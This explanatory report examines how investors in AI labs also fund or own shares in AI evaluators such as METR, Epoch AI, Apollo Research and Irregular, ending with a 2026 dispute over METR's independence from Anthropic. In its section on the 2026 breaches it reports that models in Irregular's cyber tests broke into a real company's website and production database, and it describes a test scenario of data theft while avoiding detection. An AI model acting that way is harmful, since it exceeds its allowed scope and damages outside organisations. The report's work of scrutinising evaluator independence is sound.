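Schmidt's tie to Anthropic is much less well documented. He took part in the Series A. Anthropic did not name him among the Series B investors, but Reuters still counted him among Anthropic's key investors when the company prepared to list its shares in 2026. The size of his stake is not public. He also led Google, which owns DeepMind and has invested in Anthropic.

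Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, fund Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mainly supports academic research. Its AI safety programme, which receives a small part of the foundation's budget, had $10 million in 2025 and made 27 grants, averaging about $370,000 each. The foundation's other AI work is more concerned with finding beneficial uses for the technology and speeding up its progress. Schmidt therefore gains if Anthropic grows, while his foundation funds both the advancement of AI and research into its risks.

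METR lists Schmidt Sciences among its supporters but does not disclose how much it gave, so readers cannot tell whether the money covered 1% of METR's budget or 20%. By contrast, SFF's table lists Tallinn's grants to METR to the nearest thousand dollars. METR's ban on gifts from lab employees does not cover Schmidt, who is an outside shareholder.

Tallinn's and Schmidt's giving sometimes overlaps. In 2022, SFF sent $389,000 of Tallinn's money to Convergent Research, a science nonprofit, through a charitable fund named after the Schmidts.

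### Macroscopic Ventures

Four people founded Macroscopic in Switzerland in 2019. The organisation makes grants and invests in companies. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists its aims as preventing conflicts involving advanced AI, stopping malevolent or fanatical people from misusing AI, and improving the welfare of AI systems. Macroscopic gave about $30 million in 2025 and planned to give about $100 million in 2026.

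Macroscopic is a nonprofit with no owners to take out profits, so when it sells shares at a gain, the money presumably stays in the organisation and pays for grants or further investments. FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic, most of which seems to have gone into the Series B, would have been worth $43.3 billion, or about 87 times as much, at the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading. If Macroscopic bought its Series B shares on the same terms and kept them, shares that cost it $1.2 million would cover its entire 2026 budget. Its Series A shares would have gained even more, because Anthropic was worth less in 2021. This calculation ignores any restrictions on selling, and Macroscopic may already have sold some of the shares.

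Macroscopic's managers don't profit personally from Anthropic's success, but it lets their organisation hire more people and make larger grants. Coefficient's rule of giving its shares in AI companies to a malaria charity is designed to prevent this.

Macroscopic, one of Anthropic's first investors, matters less for evaluation than it would if it mostly funded evaluators. The EA Forum lists four past grantees: the Institute for Law and AI, the Center on Long-Term Risk, an ethics programme at New York University and the Cooperative AI Foundation. They do research and legal work rather than test models for labs. The Center on Long-Term Risk shows how concentrated the funding is, because three of the first investors in Anthropic have supported it. It has received money from Macroscopic, about $3 million from Tallinn through SFF since 2021, and $155,000 from Moskovitz in 2026.

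### The AI Safety Fund

Tallinn and Schmidt also contributed alongside the labs to the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, announced in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. The other contributors were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The fund's main purpose was to support independent researchers developing better ways to evaluate AI models and to attack them to find weaknesses.

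The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, administered the fund with support from an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and experienced grantmakers. People from the industry therefore had a say in the process, but no single lab could choose its own evaluator.

Pooling donations makes it harder to connect a donor with a particular grant, which protects grantees from pressure, but it also mixes the labs' money with other donors'. An organisation like METR, which takes no money from AI companies, could accept a grant from Tallinn but would have to think harder about one from a fund to which he and Anthropic had both contributed.

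The pool was also small, and Tallinn alone gave nearly twice as much to the seven organisations in the table above. The fund now seems to be winding down, so it offers little evidence on whether this model could support a whole field of evaluators.

### Influence, profits and the race

One of the main reasons Tallinn has given for investing in companies he considers dangerous is to "displace money that doesn't care", as he told Semafor. On this view, if someone is going to own part of a lab, it may as well be someone who worries about the risks and can raise them with the founders.

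By 2023 Tallinn thought this plan had failed. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research, and Anthropic and the other labs he had funded did not sign it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious lab, and credited it with holding back its chatbot Claude while it dealt with safety concerns. But he wasn't sure anyone should be building such systems, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power companies may use to train them.

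His other reason for investing is to have more money to give away. In an online exchange with critics, he summarised his policy as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He expects his giving to matter most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares should be worth the most, so they work as a hedge.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so if dangerous AI arrives within a few years, Tallinn may not be able to turn his gains into grants in time. He named the difficulty of selling, along with cryptocurrency prices, as a limit on how much he could give. SFF's grants up to 2025 are therefore weak evidence of whether his Anthropic investment will pay for safety work on a large scale. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 should make that easier to judge.

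Critics object that Tallinn's investment in Anthropic helped to start another competitor in the race to build powerful AI. Tallinn replied that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that Anthropic would have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps at a higher valuation. He thought its founders had preferred investors like him because they did not want the profit motive to strongly influence their early strategy.

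This answer is plausible, but it undermines his first reason for investing. If Anthropic could easily have replaced his money, it did not need to listen to him to keep the investment. His influence would then depend on the founders' respect for him, which he might have had without owning any shares.

The answer is also more convincing for one investor than for a group. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Macroscopic could each say that the round would have gone ahead without them. But if all of them had refused, and other people worried about AI had done the same, Anthropic might have lost more than money. One critic argued that it could have lost much of its early support in the safety community, though the community would then have lost its influence over the company. Tallinn called the general criticism fair because he thought he should consider what happens when people like him all follow the same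 policy. He also thought it plausible, though he wasn't sure, that having sympathetic investors had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

At least one person in the same circles turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans, and he worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn said that he had also hesitated over signalling approval, and had discussed it at the time with Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI. He did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined, though he acknowledged that a difference might still become apparent.

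## Venture funds that back both AI labs and commercial testing firms

Venture capital funds sometimes buy shares in both a lab and a commercial firm that tests its models. The clearest case is Sequoia Capital, a large American fund. It has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and in Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests the hacking abilities of models from several labs.

### Which funds own shares in both

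Venture funds used to avoid backing competitors. In 2020 Sequoia gave up a $21 million investment in the payments start-up Finix because Finix competed with Stripe, another Sequoia investment, according to Storyboard18. AI labs now need so much money that they increasingly share investors. Sequoia first invested in OpenAI in 2021, according to Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026). By January 2026 it had also invested in xAI and was in talks to invest in Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI backer Sequoia Capital in talks to join Anthropic’s proposed $25B megaround* (2026). In May Sequoia and three other firms led Anthropic's $65 billion round.

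Sam Altman testified in 2025 that investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in competitors, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sequoia Capital is Reportedly Joining Anthropic’s Latest Funding Round*. As Altman described it, the rule protects OpenAI's secrets from rival labs. Buying shares in a testing firm would not trigger it, even though testers may handle models before release.

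The table covers three commercial firms that test or rank models.

| Testing firm | Named investors | Their known stakes in developers | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Sequoia, Redpoint, Swish Ventures and individuals; Thrive and Greenoaks in talks (September 2026) | Sequoia: OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Greenoaks: Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the British government |
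| Vals AI | Andreessen Horowitz, 8VC, Bloomberg Beta, Pear VC, HRT Ventures, NextLadder Ventures; possibly Sequoia | Not stated in the funding announcements | Labs and businesses |
| LMArena | Felicis, UC Investments, Andreessen Horowitz, Kleiner Perkins, Lightspeed, Laude Ventures, The House Fund, LDVP | Not stated in the funding announcements | AI developers |

Investors with missing entries may still own shares in labs. Andreessen Horowitz led the Vals round in August 2026, but *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not mention any shares in labs. Andreessen Horowitz's legal notice links to a list of its funds' investments, but the list leaves out companies that have not agreed to be named. *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (Cooley, 2026), a notice from the law firm that advised LMArena, names eight investors but does not describe their other holdings.

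Sequoia's link to Vals is uncertain. Sacra's *Vals AI*, a company profile, lists Sequoia among the investors in a $5 million round in 2024. Neither Vals nor 8VC, which led that round, mentioned Sequoia when announcing the new round, but Sequoia may not have invested again.

Irregular's ties to Anthropic's investors may soon grow. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* reported in September 2026 that Thrive Capital and Greenoaks were leading a new round, which had not closed. Greenoaks had led Anthropic's May round alongside Sequoia. If the Irregular round closes, Greenoaks and Sequoia will both have helped lead rounds at the two companies.

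### What Irregular tests and who pays

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs. CTech reported that Sequoia put in $30 million and invested again a few weeks later in a round of about $50 million. Irregular (2025) said it already had millions of dollars in annual revenue. It describes the labs as its customers, so a model's developer presumably pays for the test, but its prices are not public.

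Before a release, Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations on the new model and an older one for comparison. It usually has 48 to 72 hours to do this, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. In one scenario, a model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company steal sensitive data by surveying the company's systems, finding private keys, extracting the data and trying to avoid detection.

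Irregular publishes some of its methods. Anthropic and the British government use its SOLVE framework to judge cyber risks, and Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes a paper it wrote with RAND, a research institute, on preventing the theft of AI models. Results for particular models seem to appear mainly in system cards, the documents that labs publish about their models, so a lab writes the main public account of a test it commissioned. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* lists four OpenAI models whose system cards cite the firm's work.

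Nevo told Globes that Irregular was also improving the defensive abilities of labs' models and helping to train them to be safer. The firm could end up testing safeguards that it had helped to design, a conflict like Arthur Andersen's at Enron.

### The breaches of 2026

Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company in the data-theft scenario, but their checks missed a real website that matched it. The test environment also gave the models internet access they were not supposed to have. In a few runs, models mistook the real site for part of the exercise and broke into it, reaching a production database. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations.

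Anthropic publicly disclosed its incidents on 30 July, and OpenAI and Meta followed in early August. Google did not confirm until mid-September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular had told the affected developers in late July.

On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the firm had declined to say whether other clients were affected. Irregular presumably knew about Google by then. It later said it had timed its report to follow its customers' statements "out of respect for their respective processes".

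Irregular made sure that the hacked organisations were notified, and a supplier normally has to protect its clients' confidential information. But for about six weeks after Irregular refused to answer, readers did not know that a fourth lab was involved. The delay shows how much control a paying customer can have over a tester's public statements.

After the four labs disclosed the breaches, many people took them as a sign that AI models were escaping human control. Irregular argues that the breaches show nothing notable about any particular model, because the site was poorly protected and most frontier models could have broken in. Constantin largely agrees with Irregular, treating the breaches as one supplier's failure rather than four labs losing control of their models.

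This reading suits Irregular's customers and an investor with shares in several of them. It is still plausible, since models from four competing companies made the same mistake in the same environment. However, nobody had told the models to attack a real website, and their failure to recognise that they had left the simulation is a useful finding in itself. Outsiders have little evidence to settle the question. Lahav later blamed human error and time pressure, but Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* noted that he had disclosed few technical details.

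There is no evidence that Sequoia influenced the tests or the timing of the disclosures. The time pressure is easier to connect to Irregular's business, because a lab about to release a model wants results quickly. Irregular now plans to agree more clearly with its customers on each test's set-up and to review more of the models' actions by hand.

### What Sequoia could lose from a damaging result

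Sequoia has not published the size of its stakes, but suppose, for illustration, that it owns 10% of Irregular and $1 billion of Anthropic shares. At the $1.5 billion valuation reported in September, the Irregular stake would be worth $150 million.

Suppose Irregular publishes a finding that cuts Anthropic's value by 5%, and Anthropic responds by ending its contract with Irregular, which cuts Irregular's value by a third. Sequoia would lose $50 million on each stake, or $100 million in total. An investor with the same stake in Irregular and no Anthropic shares would lose only $50 million.

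Sequoia also owns shares in OpenAI and xAI, so if customers left Anthropic for one of them, it would recover some of its loss. A fund with shares in several labs therefore has less reason to want a flattering result for any one of them, and more reason to dislike a finding that frightens customers away from all of them or leads governments to restrict the industry.

The breaches seem to have cost Irregular's investors little. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic said they were still working with the firm. It also gave CNBC's figure of $450 million for Irregular's value in September 2025. The valuation under discussion a year later was more than three times as high. Nevo said the bad publicity had done no damage and that the firm's work with the major labs had expanded over the past year.

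His account is consistent with labs valuing Irregular's work despite a serious mistake, or with their having few alternatives. Either way, the mistake embarrassed the labs less than a finding that one of their models was unsafe to release would have, so his account is weak evidence of how they would treat a tester that reported such a finding.

### How Vals AI and LMArena defend their independence

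Vals AI builds benchmarks from the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. In August 2026 it raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million. In *Series A*, its co-founder Krishnan (2026) called Vals "the independent evaluator of artificial intelligence". He wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had all cited Vals's results in the documents they publish about their models, and that Vals's revenue had grown to eight times its 2025 total.

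According to 8VC's *Announcing Our Investment in Vals* (2026), Vals's customers include labs, which use it to see how well their models do real work, and businesses, which use it to decide which models to buy. 8VC calls Vals "a party with no model to sell". That is true of Vals itself, but an investor that also owned part of a lab would have a financial interest in that lab's models.

Vals can point to several safeguards. It keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them, publishes sample sets, and has released some of its testing software as open source. Its customers include competing labs, so if it inflated one lab's score, the others would have reason to complain. The businesses that use its benchmarks to choose models are probably the best safeguard, because a bank that picks the wrong model based on a bad benchmark loses money.

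Those safeguards have limits. Keeping the questions private stops labs from cheating, but it also stops outsiders from checking each score. Businesses have less reason to pay for tests of extreme risks than for tests of accounting or legal work. Vals has begun to publish risk benchmarks, including one on cyberattacks, but demand for them may come mostly from labs and governments.

Li and colleagues compare Vals with the credit rating agencies Moody's and S&P, which they present as independent scorekeepers. But those agencies earn much of their money from the companies whose debt they rate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed, even though they competed with each other, published their methods and had many customers. The comparison is good, but it supports critics of this business model at least as much as it supports the model's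 investors.

LMArena ranks models with the help of an online community. Two researchers from the University of California, Berkeley founded it in 2023. Chowdhry (2025), in *LMArena*, describes the platform as neutral and reproducible. Its valuation tripled in seven months to $1.7 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The university system's investment arm is one of its main investors and led its first large round with Andreessen Horowitz, which later led the Vals round. Andreessen Horowitz has therefore backed two firms that score the same labs' models.

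### How venture money differs from grants

The partners who run a venture fund typically keep about 20% of its profits. If Sequoia made $1 billion on its Anthropic shares, its partners would receive roughly $200 million under those terms, and the fund's outside investors would receive the rest. By contrast, Moskovitz says he no longer benefits personally from his Anthropic shares.

A commercial tester also needs labs as customers. METR can refuse all payments from AI companies because donors cover its costs. If Irregular did the same, it would lose much of its business, and Sequoia's shares in it would lose much of their value. Irregular's investor and its contracts therefore both give it a reason to keep the labs satisfied. A donor who owned Anthropic shares, by contrast, could still tell METR to publish whatever it found without reducing METR's income.

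Disclosure requirements are also weaker. US private foundations must list their grants in public tax filings, but private companies generally do not have to disclose their shareholders or customers. Irregular's ties are known largely because the firm and its investors advertised them. Sequoia's announcement named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as labs that work with Irregular, but did not mention that Sequoia owned shares in OpenAI.

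*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* tried to map these relationships using 75 public system cards. It traced 519 evaluations to the organisations that did them and found that 68% were internal, leaving about 166 done by others. Some outside evaluators had received money from developers they helped to evaluate. The study could count only funding that evaluators and funders had disclosed, so the real overlap may be larger.

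A developer can fund an evaluator through fees or grants, as OpenAI did when it paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, or by buying shares. Buying shares would create the closest tie, because the developer would profit from the evaluator's growth and might have a say in how it was run. Apollo Research refuses equity investment from organisations it evaluates. The named investors in Irregular, Vals and LMArena include no AI labs.

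Sequoia's stake in Anthropic would not disqualify Irregular under Anthropic's standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, because the shares belong to the fund rather than to Irregular. Anthropic's standard on financial dependence is harder to apply because Irregular has not published how much of its revenue comes from Anthropic.

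## What evaluators disclose about their funding and what they refuse

Irregular names its customers but not how much they pay. Some nonprofit evaluators disclose much more about their funding, though they differ on which funding they refuse. METR takes no money from labs, Apollo Research asks labs to pay the market rate, and Epoch AI does some work for labs and lists it on its website.

### The written rules

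The table compares these three with MATS, the training programme, which accounts for its gifts in unusual detail.

| Organisation | Money from labs | Gifts from lab employees | Free model access | Donors it names | Conflict policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses it | Refuses them | Accepts large amounts, gives no value | 17, without amounts | Published in full |
| Epoch AI | Accepts contracts | Not covered on its funders page | Not covered on its funders page | All who give $70,000 or more, nearly always with amounts | Short rules on its funders page |
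| Apollo Research | Asks for fair market fees, refuses other grants and investments | Not covered in its norms | Not covered in its norms | None in its norms | Published in summary |
| MATS | Lists no cash from labs | Not covered on its transparency page | Lists credits, usually with an estimated value | Gifts as small as $400, with dates | Published in full |

Each organisation may have internal rules on the points it doesn't cover in public.

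METR and Apollo Research disagree most about fees. METR believes independent funding helps keep its research accurate. Apollo argues that evaluators should earn fair pay, as people do in larger and older industries, and plans to ask for fees until the field develops other ways to fund the work.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators at Anthropic, and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will do the work.

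A lab can influence an evaluator by controlling what it publishes, as well as by funding it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish the review, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story on NDTV. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio broader rights afterwards.

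Epoch AI's threshold for listing a donation is $70,000, and it may leave out paid engagements under $30,000. Four $29,000 contracts with one lab, worth $116,000 in total, might therefore not appear on the page. METR names its donors but gives no threshold or amounts, so readers cannot tell which gave the most.

### METR's rules

Besides donations, METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, which it advises on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

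Protos quoted METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which says METR "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". This aim sets no limit on how much one donor may give or what else the donor may own. The policy also applies a reasonable-person test to METR's ties.

Free model access is probably the hardest case under that test. Labs charge for their models by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI have all given METR access and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. SE Gyges argues that accepting them undermines METR's refusal of cash, because tokens are the main product the labs sell. Gyges thinks METR's tokens would be worth many millions of dollars if resold, but adds that METR is too professional to resell them.

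Gyges offers no calculation, and METR gives no figure that would confirm or refute the claim. Such gifts are not difficult to value. MATS, for example, lists $120,000 of ChatGPT and Codex access from OpenAI in 2026, $100,000 of credits from Google in 2025 and $35,000 from Anthropic in 2024.

The purpose of the tokens also matters. An evaluator can hardly test an unreleased model unless the lab gives it access, and charging for that access would make outside scrutiny more expensive. Tokens for ordinary research and engineering are closer to a gift, since they save METR money it would otherwise spend. A donor could cover that cost instead. In July 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for compute.

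METR's need for the labs' cooperation shows in its *Featured Research*, where 19 of the 22 assessments are labelled "Partnership" and three "No company involvement". Those three assess models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Every assessment of an American lab's model on the list therefore involved the lab in some way. The labels are good practice because they tell readers whether the lab took part.

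### Gifts from lab employees

METR used to accept donations from some employees of AI labs, but it refused them from senior decision-makers at the labs and kept employees' gifts below 50% of its funding. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, described this old rule in *FYI*, a fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post is probably from 2025, since a reply to it mentioned METR's 2024 award from the Audacious Project as "last year".

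Barnes said that METR had to compete with the labs for researchers, whose pay was rising fast, and that trouble raising money limited its hiring. Lab employees were an obvious source of donations because many were well paid and worried about the same risks. But the old rule set a high limit on their donations, so if METR had raised $71 million under it, nearly $35.5 million could have come from employees of the companies it was testing.

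METR now refuses all donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, according to its *Why donate?*. The words "at the direction of" prevent employees from giving through a donor-advised fund instead. METR had made the change by September 2026, when Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reported it during the dispute over METR's independence.

The new rule is much stricter, and it became more expensive to follow once Anthropic listed its shares and its employees could donate more of their wealth. It still has gaps. As METR words it, the ban applies to employees, so a former lab employee who still owns shares in the lab could apparently donate. METR recommends giving through Every.org, a donation website that passes on gifts in batches. Unless Every.org includes each donor's name and employer, METR has to rely on donors to follow the rule.

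Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. In an online comment, she wrote that she had sold all her OpenAI equity the previous year to limit real or perceived conflicts with METR's work. She also disclosed a promise not to disparage OpenAI, which rules about money would not have required her to reveal. The promise was part of an agreement she signed on leaving the company, though legal advice had since led her to think it was probably unenforceable.

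### Who pays METR

METR's first large institutional award came through the Audacious Project in October 2024. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the project committed about $38 million to Canary, a collaboration between METR and RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, and about $17 million of this was for METR. In August 2026, METR announced $71 million in new commitments over the previous six months, about four times its share of the Audacious Project award.

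At least three of the funders METR names are linked to Anthropic's shareholders: SFF through Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences through Eric Schmidt, and the individual donors from Jane Street through their firm.

Schmidt's and Tallinn's links are the closest, because they own shares and fund the programmes that support METR. Tallinn's money is a small part of METR's budget. His 2026 award, including matching money, was at most about $2.2 million, or about 3% of the $71 million.

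Other links are less direct. RAND (2024) named some members of the group that finances the Audacious Project, including MacKenzie Scott and the Gates Foundation. Scott's fortune came from shares in Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Bill Gates made his at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. RAND did not identify the members who paid for Canary, so neither link shows that money from an investor in a lab reached METR.

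Almost any wealthy donor will have a link this loose to a lab. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are among the world's largest listed companies, and Anthropic went public in November 2026. Foundations with ordinary endowments, such as Pew and Packard, probably own some of these shares through investment funds. An evaluator that refused every donor with a stake in a lab would have almost no donors left to ask. A more practical test would be whether a donor holds an unusually large part of their wealth in one lab or provides an unusually large part of the evaluator's budget.

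Money that passes through several organisations is harder to trace. Gyges alleges that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had financed. Gyges suspects that RAND and Coefficient had a tacit understanding that the money would go to METR, but concedes that there is no proof. METR does not name RAND in its general list of supporters, though the list ends with "many others". METR could avoid such disputes by publishing the original source of each large grant as well as who passed it on.

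METR doesn't treat all information about its funding as public. Its staff sort information, including on funding and relationships with labs, into six levels of confidentiality, from public to visible only to a small internal group (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). The list of funders on METR's website is a selection, and readers cannot tell what METR left out. Some secrecy is reasonable, for example when a donor wants privacy or a grant isn't final.

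### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems written with more than 60 mathematicians. It kept most of them private because a model that had seen the answers in training could score well without being able to solve the problems.

OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, but Epoch did not disclose this at first. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the benchmark's problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper at about the same time. The funding became widely known in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong complained that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about it.

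Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership with OpenAI until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch had made a mistake and should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Besiroglu said it had verbally agreed not to train its models on them.

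Epoch published more of the terms later that month. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch was preparing another set of 50 for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, so that Epoch could check whether a model did equally well on problems whose answers OpenAI had never seen.

Because of the secrecy, mathematicians who might have refused to write problems for an AI company, or asked for more money, had no chance to do so. Readers of the o3 announcement could not know that OpenAI had financed the test and held most of the answers. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, but outsiders had only a verbal promise to rely on.

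Epoch's later conduct is some evidence that OpenAI's funding of the benchmark did not get the company a favourable score. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, far below OpenAI's figure. The two results weren't directly comparable, because OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power and on a different selection of problems, but Epoch's result was still awkward for OpenAI.

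Epoch now lists its work for labs, including three engagements with OpenAI and three with Google DeepMind. The OpenAI engagements are the original FrontierMath contract, a 2026 audit of the benchmark's data, and a 2026 tool for checking solutions to unsolved problems. Also in 2026, Google DeepMind had Epoch evaluate its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath, a benchmark financed by its competitor OpenAI. Some recent funding for the benchmark came from philanthropy, including a Schmidt Sciences grant for a pilot with unsolved problems.

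Before taking on a project, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors do not subsidise companies. It promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry.

That promise would have covered both things Epoch kept quiet about in 2024, OpenAI's funding and its access to the answers. But it has no deadline. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support in December 2024, about six weeks after releasing the benchmark, and the promise as worded would still allow a contract with the same delay. Contributors would be better protected if Epoch promised to name the sponsor before they started work.

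Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It argues that any gains will give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most, much as Tallinn hopes to make money from AI and spend it on safety. Epoch does not list the stocks, so it may own part of a company whose models it scores, such as Google's parent company, Alphabet. The holdings are probably too small and diversified to affect any particular score, but Epoch could remove the doubt by publishing them or excluding companies it evaluates.

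### What the rules leave out

Evaluators' funding rules mostly cover money that comes directly from labs, and sometimes money from lab employees. Evaluators have said much less about what their donors own.

Apollo Research's published rules would require it to refuse a $300,000 gift from Anthropic, but in 2026 Moskovitz provided $306,000 for Apollo through SFF. This did not break these rules, because Moskovitz is not an organisation that Apollo evaluates, and his Anthropic shares now belong to his foundation.

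Apollo's rule targets the riskier donor, since Anthropic has more at stake in a particular evaluation than Moskovitz does. But Apollo could also ask large donors, in a published rule, to declare their holdings, which would be a small burden on Apollo.

Anthropic's standard has a similar gap. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists four requirements: independence, expertise, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Anthropic bans evaluators from owning its equity, but the ban does not cover shares held by an evaluator's donor or by Sequoia.

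Anthropic's rule against financial dependence might, in an extreme case, cover an evaluator funded indirectly by an Anthropic shareholder. Coefficient has provided about 96% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount, and most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures. If Anthropic shares made up 18% of Good Ventures' assets, a rough estimate, halving Anthropic's value would reduce those assets by 9%, which would probably have little effect on Epoch. If the shares made up 43%, the loss would be about 21%, and Coefficient might have to cut its grants. Epoch would then depend to some degree on Anthropic's success, although it has received almost no money from the company.

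Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers team members and their families, but does not clearly cover the couple whose foundation supplies the money.

### Would an auditor's rules cover a donor's shares?

Financial auditors have dealt with these problems for much longer. US securities regulators bar an accounting firm, the staff working on an audit and their close relatives from owning shares in the company they audit. More broadly, the regulators ask whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think the accountant capable of impartial judgement.

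The specific bans would not cover Tallinn or Schmidt, who, as far as anyone has reported, are neither on METR's staff nor related to anyone who is. The bans were written for accounting firms, which live on fees and do not normally have donors. The broader test could cover a donor, depending on how much the evaluator needed the money and how much the donor stood to gain. Tallinn's 3% would probably pass that test. Nobody outside METR and Schmidt Sciences can apply it to Schmidt, because the sizes of his investment in Anthropic and his foundation's grant to METR are not publicly known.

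It's also uncertain whether METR should be held to an auditor's standard. The forum post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. METR described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, and said it could develop the science of evaluation without becoming an auditor. That answer was reasonable when METR was running experiments on a few models, but it is less convincing now that METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports and has staff working inside the company. Readers are likely to rely on its conclusions much as they would on an audit.

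A common rule could be simpler than an auditor's. For example, an evaluator could name, in each report on a lab, any donor that supplies more than 10% of its income and is known to own shares in that lab. It would not have to refuse any money. Epoch would have to name Good Ventures whenever it published scores for Anthropic's models, assuming Good Ventures holds the shares. METR would not have to name Tallinn, and would have to name Schmidt only if his foundation's grant made up more than 10% of METR's income.

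The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations that proposes common conditions for independent testing, could apply such a rule across the field. METR says on its *Careers* page that it contributed to the Forum's AEF-1 standard. When evaluators compete for the same donors, each has little reason to ask alone about the donors' investments, but they would lose less by asking together.

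## The 2026 dispute over METR's independence from Anthropic

METR's funding became a public controversy in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive had just proposed METR as an outside inspector for his company, and a writer on X accused METR of depending on the value of Anthropic's shares. The dispute was still going at the end of November, by which time METR had a team working inside Anthropic and had contradicted one of the company's main safety claims.

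### New money and a new inquiry

On 14 August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. It planned to study what AI agents can do unaided, track how far AI is speeding up its own development, test monitoring systems and investigate incidents.

Protos doubled the $71 million figure and reported "annualized" commitments of $142 million. That is misleading, because donors often pay commitments over several years, and nothing suggests that METR raises $71 million every six months. The previous November, METR (2025) wrote that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. At $15 million a year, $71 million would last almost five years. METR has taken on more work since then and will probably spend faster, but it does not have a budget of $142 million a year.

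In early September Anthropic announced that METR would spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into outside systems. METR would have access to employees and internal transcripts. Anthropic left open the possibility of an extension, according to *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile commentary from Blaze Media. METR had been working inside the company since 12 August on a separate review of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research.

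On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on labs to slow down and to take in embedded evaluators, which are outside organisations whose staff work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. Infobae reported that he named METR as a suitable organisation.

### What Kevin Bass alleged

Two days later Kevin Bass (kevinnbass, 2026) posted on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. The post had nearly 5 million views by the time Protos covered it.

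Bass claimed that Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares, now worth more than $7 billion, into Good Ventures, where they made up most of the portfolio. He called Good Ventures the "overwhelming funder" of a network of organisations around Anthropic, including those that funded METR. He argued that many of METR's funders would fail if Anthropic did, and that METR would gain money and power over AI if Anthropic succeeded. Bass concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and asked Congress to investigate. He also claimed that the same money paid for alarming journalism about AI, which in his view helped Anthropic towards regulatory capture, the bending of rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain.

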